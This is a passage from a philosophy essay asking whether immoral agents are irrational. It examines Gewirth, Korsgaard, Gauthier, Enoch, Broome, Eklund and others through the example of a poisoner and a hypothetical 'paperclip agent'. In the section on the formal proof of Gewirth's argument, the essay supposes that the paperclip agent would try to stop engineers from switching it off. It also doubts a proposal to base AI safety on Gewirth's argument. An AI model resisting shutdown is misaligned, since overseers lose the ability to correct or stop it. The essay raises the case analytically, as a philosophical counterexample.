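6. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

"Good" in the first step means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards a successful burglary as good. "Well-being" covers life, health and whatever else people need to act effectively. Gewirth claimed that every agent must accept, on pain of contradiction, that people have rights. He did not claim to prove directly that they have them. If he was right, the poisoner contradicts herself by killing her partner, whatever she cares about.

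Williams finds nothing wrong with the final step. If being an agent is enough to give me a right, it gives you one too. The poisoner cannot easily avoid that step by claiming her right on narrower grounds, such as her unusual intelligence. She would then have to admit that she would have no right to her freedom if she were less intelligent, even though she would need it just as much.

The step from 3 to 4 is much weaker. Pomona College's course handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) sets out a proof by contradiction. Suppose other people have no obligation to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then they may take them away, so I may go without them. But I have already accepted that I *must* have them, so the supposition is false.

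But "I must have them" expresses a need and "I may go without them" expresses a permission, so the two do not conflict. A shopkeeper who must keep her customers to stay in business can admit that a rival may open a shop across the road. The poisoner can similarly say that she must stay alive to own the firm but that nobody has a duty to let her live. A defender of Gewirth could reply that the shopkeeper can find another trade, whereas nobody can pursue any purpose without life and freedom. This difference makes the need greater but does not make it a right.

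Williams objects to the same step. Suppose I demand that other people leave my freedom alone. I have to grant that they are as rational in making their demands on me as I am in making mine, but that doesn't oblige me to obey them. Gewirth's defenders may say that if I do not forbid others to interfere with me, I permit it, which I can hardly want to do. Williams answers that I may not be making rules at all. We can often take something as permitted if a legal code does not mention it, but where nobody has made any laws, the lack of a prohibition is not permission. He quotes the egoist Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

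Williams also asks why an agent who does make demands should demand only freedom in general. She wants freedom for the sake of her particular projects, so she could also demand that others not interfere with those. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) answers that prudence, as Gewirth understood it, requires people to identify with the role of an agent in general, who wants to succeed in whatever she may do. This makes sense for a young person who does not yet know what she will want from life, but less sense for the paperclip agent, which will only ever have one purpose. Even the young person might conclude only that she needs freedom very badly, without demanding it from others.

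Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated a version of Gewirth's argument into a formal language for a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference. The program verified the whole proof, but to make it valid they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and is possible, then it ought to be the case.

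They describe this "ought" as instrumental, but their symbol for it does not record whose purposes it serves. They also define a right as an obligation that nobody interfere. Much of the step from one agent's need to everyone else's duty therefore depends on the added premise. Suppose engineers are about to switch off the paperclip agent. It needs to keep running to make clips, so staying on is a necessary good from its point of view. It does not follow that the engineers ought to leave it on, and the agent need not think that they ought to. It only has to try to stop them. The proof shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the expanded premises, but an amoralist can reject the added one without contradicting herself.

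Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose in *Safety without alignment* to base the safety of artificial agents on Gewirth's argument. They expect human values to fade from these agents as the agents develop, while the agents' rationality can only increase. But if a perfectly consistent agent can deny that its needs give it rights, becoming more rational will not make it moral. The paper also leaves open whether the part of an agent that proves theorems should control the part that pursues its goals. An agent might prove Gewirth's principle and not act on it, like the mind that infers that rescuing a toddler is "fuzzle" and leaves the toddler on the tracks.

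### Korsgaard: valuing one's own humanity

Christine Korsgaard, who also argued that the means-end rule cannot stand alone, thinks that morality follows from the kind of mind we have. Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), reasons as follows:

1. People can stand back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons to act.
2. They get their reasons from a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being a parent, a psychiatrist or a Christian.
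3. A person can give up any one of these identities, but she needs some identity, because she is a reflective animal who could not otherwise act.
4. So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value herself as a reflective animal, which is to value her own humanity.
5. So she must value everyone's humanity.

We often talk as if the second step were true. People refuse to do something because they "couldn't live with themselves" afterwards, and a psychiatrist may think that psychiatrists just don't betray a patient's confidence. On Korsgaard's view, even someone who acts on every whim follows a principle, because they treat the desire of the moment as a reason.

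The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso's identity could include a code of strength and honour, and that he could feel bound by it to kill. Korsgaard agreed that the Mafioso is in a sense bound, but thought he would give up his code if he reflected far enough to see that he must value humanity. Her answer therefore depends on the last two steps.

Critics of step 4 have asked why something must be valuable just because nothing else could be valuable without it. Cures would be worthless if nobody were ever ill, but we do not conclude that illness is valuable. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, replies that she does not need such a general principle. On her view, the normal way to value people is to treat what matters to them as worth pursuing. When I pursue something just because it matters to me, I treat myself this way and so show that I value myself.

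This is plausible for someone who chooses strawberry ice cream over vanilla, but less so for someone who spends her life protecting a forest. She thinks the forest is worth protecting, and would be surprised to hear that she was protecting it because its survival was one of her interests. Korsgaard would answer that nothing has value until somebody values it. Korsgaard may be right, but in our puzzle, moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and the woman may believe the same about the value of her forest. If the woman is wrong, she is mistaken about where value comes from, but her attitudes are coherent.

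One objection to step 5 is that a person could value only her own humanity. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone does not rule this out, since it shows only that your humanity gives you reasons, as mine gives me reasons. She argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words. If I call your name, you cannot hear it as mere noise, and if you tell me that I am hurting you, I hear a reason to stop. But we can understand a reason without sharing it. A general who works out why the enemy must hold a bridge does not thereby acquire a reason to help them hold it.

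Korsgaard allows that moral laws might not always override laws that come from narrower identities. So even if both steps are sound, the poisoner could accept that her partner's humanity matters and still put her identity as head of the firm first.

### Worsnip's objection to the Kantian chain

Worsnip thinks that Kantian arguments of this kind fail to show that immoral people are incoherent. He concentrates on a version by Julia Markovits, who holds that it is incoherent to value a means without valuing the more fundamental end it serves. On her view, if you value flossing your teeth, you must value healthy teeth, and therefore avoiding pain or living longer, and therefore yourself, and therefore humanity. Markovits thinks that starting from any other end would lead to the same conclusion.

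Worsnip objects that we should be able to recognise incoherence without first deciding what people have good reason to do. Someone who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that sales taxes are legitimate is incoherent, and people who disagree about taxes can agree on this. In the flossing example, by contrast, valuing flossing but not healthy teeth seems odd only because we can't think of another good reason to floss. A man who valued flossing for its own sake would have a peculiar value, but his attitudes would be coherent.

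A combination of attitudes can also be bad without being incoherent. In another of Worsnip's examples, you have good reason to propose to your partner tonight and good reason to watch a gory horror film together tonight, but doing both would be a terrible idea. If you intend to do both because you think it would be wonderful, you are unreasonable but not incoherent.

It would be incoherent to value flossing as a means to healthy teeth but not value healthy teeth. But this kind of consistency only requires a person to value the ends for which she values other things. The paperclip agent values wire for the sake of clips, and clips for their own sake, so consistency doesn't require it to value humanity.

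A Kantian could use "incoherent" more broadly, to cover people who are wrong about what makes their ends worth pursuing. Worsnip replies that this would defeat the purpose of the argument. Markovits wants a standard that people can accept even if they disagree about what reasons they have, and an amoralist has no cause to accept one that already includes the Kantian view of where value comes from. Worsnip thinks his objections apply to Korsgaard too, and they do seem to apply to her fourth step, which the woman with the forest can reject without being incoherent.

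### Gauthier: when it pays to be trustworthy

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), asked which dispositions would best serve an agent's own ends. Suppose two people each get 8 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But if people can partly read one another's characters, an agent may do better as a constrained maximiser, Gauthier's term for someone disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 80% of the time and are fooled by cheats 20% of the time. Otherwise, nobody cooperates. On average, constrained maximisers get 5.2 and cheats get 4.6. But if cheats fool them 40% of the time, constrained maximisers get 4.8 and cheats get 5.2.

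This disposition can look much like morality. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* suggests that our sense that there are things we "should do" may come from situations like one Parfit described, in which a driver will rescue a hitchhiker from the desert only if he can see that she will pay him once they reach town, when paying will no longer benefit her. But someone who cooperates for the benefits has no such motive to spare people who can't detect her intentions or have nothing to offer her. Gauthier accepted that animals fall outside a morality of this kind, so it doesn't protect Jane's cow. A paperclip agent with this disposition might keep a bargain with an honest supplier, but it might just as faithfully keep one to help rob a third party, even after learning that the robbery was wrong.

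### Agents and shmagents

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent, even if Korsgaard were right that nothing could count as an agent unless it valued humanity. The amoralist could say that she is content to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the aims that agency supposedly requires. A shmagent can still plan to poison someone and carry out the plan. Telling her that what she does is not really action does not yet give her a reason to do anything differently.

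Defenders of Korsgaard's approach, such as Luca Ferrero, reply that agency is not optional. A person who dislikes the rules of chess can play something else. But someone who weighs reasons to decide whether to be an agent is already acting as one, so she cannot make that decision from outside agency.

Enoch answered that being unable to leave a game does not give us a reason to play it well. If I could never get up from a chessboard, I might follow the rules and still not care about winning. A defender could reply that chess is a poor comparison, because someone stuck at the board can judge the game by standards from outside chess, while every standard we use in deciding what to do belongs to agency.

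But the features of agency that we cannot escape may not be enough to support morality. Anyone who deliberates must compare options and settle on one, and perhaps must have some tendency to take the means to her ends. The paperclip agent does all this. If we define agency so that the paperclip agent lacks it, then a mind can plan and kill effectively without being an agent. A more modest definition would include the paperclip agent, but we would still need an argument that anyone who compares options must value humanity.

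Korsgaard could reply that her argument applies only to reflective creatures like us, and that the paperclip agent never reflects on whether clips are worth having. But the poisoner is reflective and cannot stop being so. She can stand back from her wish to own the firm, ask whether owning it is worth her partner's life, and decide that it is.

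## Why a charge of irrationality should matter

An amoralist who is convinced that she is irrational in some respectable sense may still not care. Something like this happened in the 2013 exchange, when a commenter called notsonewuser told David Pearce about burning ants with a magnifying glass and admitted to enjoying it partly because the ants were suffering. If Pearce's idea of rationality ruled this out, the commenter asked, why care about being rational in that sense? No fact about the ants would be persuasive. Pearce could perhaps rewire the commenter's brain to produce empathy for insects, but the commenter didn't want him to.

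Pearce conceded that he probably couldn't change the commenter's mind without the rewiring, but said we may be equally unable to persuade someone who has no wish to learn quantum physics or probability theory. This is a fair reply if the commenter wanted an argument bound to motivate, since good arguments often fail to motivate people, but not if the request was for a normative reason to be rational. Another participant thought nobody will practise rationality without a preference for it. That may be true, but people without that preference might still have a reason to be rational, just as the man who doesn't care about the lump in his neck might still have a reason to care.

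### Whether there is a reason to be coherent

In *Rationality and Normativity*, Brunero imagines someone who admits to being irrational and then says "So what?" Telling him that rationality requires consistent beliefs doesn't answer his question. Fashion requires people not to wear socks with sandals, and Catholicism requires them to attend Mass on Sundays, but someone who violates both requirements may wonder why he should care.

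Philosophers call a set of requirements normative if people always have a reason to comply with it. Way, in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, says that morality and prudence are intuitively normative, while etiquette and freemasonry are not. Brunero adds that requirements are weakly normative if the reason to comply can be outweighed, and strongly normative if it is always decisive. Foot had classed morality with etiquette as not normative. If rationality is not normative either, a Humean who calls the poisoner rational has said little in her favour.

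The question is easy to answer if being rational means responding to the reasons one has. Someone who refuses a vaccine because he has miscalculated the risks already has decisive reason to get vaccinated, namely the risks themselves, and he needs no further reason. Likewise, the poisoner's reason to stop is that the dose will kill her partner. But the amoralist denies that this is a reason for her, and calling her irrational will not persuade her that it is.

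It is much harder to say why anyone should be coherent. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny doubted that there is always a reason to be. Suppose I believe that I ought to exercise but don't intend to, and my doctor has forbidden exercise for good medical reasons. I could become coherent by going for a run, but the run would harm me. Coherence might still be valuable for its own sake, but caring about it in that way would seem like a fetish for a tidy mind.

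The view that people always *ought* to be coherent also has problems. Brunero describes a man who believes he ought to speed through a school zone. On the wide reading of enkrasia, he can comply by giving up the belief. But if he cannot give it up, he can comply only by intending to speed, so it seems to follow that he ought to intend to speed.

Joseph Raz raised a different problem. If I ought to do something, I plausibly have some reason to do anything that would be enough to achieve it. Suppose the poisoner intends to get the firm and believes that she must buy poison to get it, but hasn't formed the intention to buy any. She could become coherent by ceasing to believe that she needs the poison. So if she ought to be coherent, she has a reason to drop a belief that her evidence supports, merely because dropping it would make her coherent. Some philosophers avoid this result by denying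 that reasons carry over to every sufficient means.

Kolodny explained why coherence still *seems* to matter. If I believe that I have conclusive reason to do something, then from my point of view I ought to do it. Someone who calls me irrational for not intending to do it is reminding me of what I already think. This explanation fits the weak-willed poisoner, who cannot easily say "so what?" because she believes that she ought to spare her partner. It doesn't fit Nora, who may never have thought she had conclusive reason to catch the ferry. It also doesn't explain why we criticise other people for incoherence even when we reject their beliefs about their reasons.

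John Broome thinks that philosophers often confuse being rational with being as one ought to be. In *Rationality versus normativity*, Broome (2021) argues that rationality depends only on a person's mind. Two people with the same mental states are equally rational even if one is about to drink gin and the other petrol, although the petrol gives only the second person a reason to put down the glass. Broome uses the same distinction to interpret Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. He takes Hume to be talking about the faculty of reason, not denying that there is a reason to prefer the scratch.

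This distinction leaves open whether people have a reason to be rational. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, looked for an argument that they do and found none that satisfied him. One suggestion is that rationality helps us achieve things we ought to achieve, but a generally useful habit may do harm on a particular occasion, as in the case of the run. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome said he believed rationality to be normative but could not prove it. Others think it is a mistake to want a proof. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that people who ask why they should do their duty are wrongly looking for a justification outside duty, and one could say the same about rationality. But it is less obvious that we should avoid incoherence for its own sake than that we should keep our promises.

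### Incoherence as a sign of something else

Benjamin Kiesewetter has a more direct answer to "so what?", which he shares with Errol Lord. They hold that an incoherent person always fails to respond to some decisive reason. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, sets out how this works for someone who believes that she ought to do something but doesn't intend to:

1. Either she has sufficient evidence that she ought to do it, or she doesn't.
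2. If she does, she has decisive reason to intend to do it, and she fails to respond to it.
3. If she doesn't, she has decisive reason not to believe that she ought to do it, and she believes it anyway.
4. So in either case, she has gone wrong about some particular attitude.

On this view, incoherence matters because it shows that there is a mistake somewhere, as when a shop's accounts don't balance. The owner has a reason to correct the mistake even if she does not care about balanced accounts as such. In the weak-willed poisoner's case, the evidence supports her belief, so the mistake is the missing intention. Her reason to form that intention is the one she had all along, that her partner will otherwise die.

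The larger theory behind this answer is that rationality consists in responding to reasons. Broome objects to this theory because he thinks the reasons people have do not depend only on their minds. Kiesewetter, in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*, replies that responding to reasons, properly understood, does depend only on the mind.

The answer works less well for ends that are merely permissible. Brunero intends to improve his department's web page, which nobody requires him to do. He believes, on good evidence, that he must contact technical support at once, and he doesn't intend to. He is permitted to have this end, his evidence supports his belief, and he has no obligation to contact anyone. He is incoherent, but he doesn't have decisive reason to change any single attitude.

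Brunero also borrows two examples from Kant. A doctor intends to heal a patient but gets distracted and never forms the intention to prepare the medicine. A murderer intends to poison someone and gets distracted in the same way. They seem to have the same defect. But if we look only for violated reasons, we have to say that they went wrong in different ways, because the doctor should have intended the means and the murderer should never have had the end. We also can't say that the murderer's absent-mindedness was a fault. I think Brunero is right that it was, though it is much less clear that the murderer had any reason to correct it by preparing the poison.

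### Why care about one's own ends?

The murderer's case shows that instrumental rationality is open to the same doubt. Suppose the murderer absent-mindedly empties her vial of poison into the sink. We tell her she has defeated her own plan, and she says "so what?" It would be strange to insist that she had a reason to be more careful.

A Humean might say that she did have a reason, because she had made owning the firm her end. Broome (2005) rejects this in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, because an end may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and a person can't give herself a reason to pursue it just by adopting it. If Broome is right, we need to know what is good about an end before we can say that someone has a reason to take the means to it. Herb has a reason to stop paying fees for circular trades if he needs the money for rent, but if he wants a high return for no reason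 at all, it is harder to say why failing to get one matters.

A better reply for the Humean is that people usually care about their ends. Someone who learns that she is defeating her own ends will normally be annoyed and change what she is doing, whereas the amoralist will not change anything when she learns that murder is wrong. This difference is real and explains why advice about means is so useful, but it is a difference in what moves people. If being unmoved does not excuse someone who ignores her own ends, the Humean needs another explanation of why it excuses the amoralist.

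### Decision theory without "should"

Ben Garfinkel found a similar tension on LessWrong. Many people there seemed to deny that there are any facts about what we should do, while arguing that some decision theories are correct and others are not. In *Realism and Rationality*, he compared them to an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one.

Newcomb's problem illustrates his argument. Both sides accept that people who take one box usually leave richer than people who take both, and that a player would get more by taking both if the contents were held fixed. They still disagree about what she should do. If there are no facts about what she should do, it is hard to see what they could be disagreeing about.

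Defining the rational choice as the one that winners make doesn't settle how to treat risk. Suppose a lottery ticket costs one point and offers a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion and one points. Buying it maximises expected points, but the buyer will almost certainly lose. If we instead define a rational agent as one that maximises expected points, then anyone who keeps the point because they prefer to maximise the expected *square root* of points is simply misusing a word. But the people who disagree about risk don't see their dispute as one about the meaning of a word.

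The strongest reply in the comments was that this kind of "should" usually expresses a fact about the means to an end. "If you want to murder someone without getting caught, you should plan carefully" means that planning makes it easier to escape, and doesn't endorse murder. Similarly, "you should use Bayes' rule to revise your beliefs" may mean only that using it helps people who want accurate beliefs. Another commenter compared such remarks to a physicist saying that two things happened at the same time. The physicist knows that simultaneity isn't absolute, and is speaking loosely about what an observer on Earth would measure.

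Garfinkel agreed that people sometimes speak this way, but doubted that they always do. Two people can accept that Bayes' rule leads to the truth given unlimited evidence, and still disagree about whether to use it in a finite life. The commenter answered that these people also disagree about an empirical question, whether the rule works well in the short run. That seems right in many cases, but it doesn't explain the disagreement over Newcomb's problem, where everyone wants money and agrees how much each kind of player gets. Someone who denies normative facts can accept this and say that nothing substantial remains in dispute. One commenter welcomed that result as progress. It removes the tension, but it also means neither choice of boxes is irrational.

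Others objected that few people on the forum held the view Garfinkel was attacking. In a 2016 survey, under 15% of respondents thought that moral statements are all false or are neither true nor false. One commenter said it was more common to accept facts about rationality and reject facts about morality. Garfinkel admitted that he might have misjudged how many people his objection applied to. But he pointed out that the usual objections to moral facts, that they would be strange and that we could hardly know them, apply equally to facts about which choice is rational. A Humean who rejects moral facts on these grounds can't then rely on facts about rationality to defend the poisoner.

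### A community with a different "ought"

Even if there are facts about what we ought to do, we can ask what is special about them. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund imagines a community with a word that plays the same practical role as our "ought" but applies to different acts. Suppose their word, "ought*", applies to whatever makes the agent richest. They use it to end deliberation, to advise their friends and to criticise people who don't act as they ought*. When the poisoner asks them what to do, they tell her she ought* to kill her partner.

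What they tell her is true, since killing her partner would make her richest. Our claim that she ought to spare her partner is also true. We may add that people ought to be guided by "ought" and not by "ought*". They will answer that people ought* to be guided by "ought*", which may also be true. A realist wanted the facts themselves to favour sparing the partner, but so far we have only shown that each community can support its own conclusion using its own word. As with the shmagency objection, showing that something falls under our concept does not yet show why anyone should use that concept.

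A realist can answer that the story is impossible, because a word's role determines what it refers to. Any word that people use exactly as we use "and" in reasoning means *and*, whatever it sounds like. Similarly, any word that people use to settle what to do, all things considered, may refer to what they ought to do. The other community would then share our concept but be wrong about which acts it applies to, so they would be saying something false when they told the poisoner to kill her partner.

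Eklund takes this answer seriously, but the answer needs more explanation than the case of "and" does. The rules for "and" specify exactly when a sentence containing it is true, whereas the practical role of "ought" is to direct people to do whatever the word applies to, without specifying which acts those are. So the realist must explain why a word with this role applies to sparing the partner rather than to getting rich.

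She can fairly add that the same problem arises outside morality. We can imagine another community that calls people "rational*" when they commit the gambler's fallacy and criticises us as "irrational*" when we avoid it. We would struggle to show them their mistake without relying on our own standards of reasoning, but few of us would conclude that their standards are just as good.

### Knowing every moral fact and still having to choose

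G. E. Moore argued that a person could know all the natural facts about her choice and still wonder what she should do. Someone choosing between two careers might know how happy each would make her and how many people each would help, and still ask which to take. Many realists conclude that there must be further, normative facts that answer her question.

Justin Clarke-Doane turns this kind of argument against the realist in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). He thinks we could know all the moral facts, and even all the facts about what we ought to do, and still face the question of what *to do*. He compares ethics with geometry. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line, while in hyperbolic geometry there are many. If we regard both as true descriptions of different mathematical spaces, no question remains about which is right, unless we want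 to know about physical space. But suppose the poisoner learns that she ought to spare her partner and ought* to kill her. Knowing both facts doesn't settle what to do, because she can't do both. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are not questions about facts.

A realist can reply that someone who asks what to do is asking what she ought to do. In a passage Garfinkel quotes, David Enoch describes a person deciding between law and philosophy. She asks about money, happiness and her father's disappointment, and finally "what should I do? What shall I do?" Enoch thinks she is trying to discover the answer, not create it. If she discovers that she should study philosophy, she has no further question to investigate. She still has to form the intention, but we should not expect a fact to do that for her, any more than we expect another premise to make the Tortoise draw its conclusion.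 The weak-willed poisoner knows what she ought to do but lacks the intention to do it.

Garfinkel gives a similar answer to people who ask why they should care about doing what they should do. He says they should care because they should do what they should do, and admits he may have nothing deeper to offer. This is a tautology, but a question that contains the word "should" may not have a more informative answer. He adds that a man who happily abuses his partner might find no use for the belief that abuse is wrong, but should still believe it and act on it.

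Clarke-Doane can object that the other community has an equally good tautology, that people ought* to do what they ought* to do. The poisoner could use that tautology to end her deliberation and form the intention to kill. To say that she would then have answered the wrong question, the realist has to show that "ought" has an authority that "ought*" lacks. The realist's reply to Clarke-Doane therefore depends on the realist's reply to Eklund.
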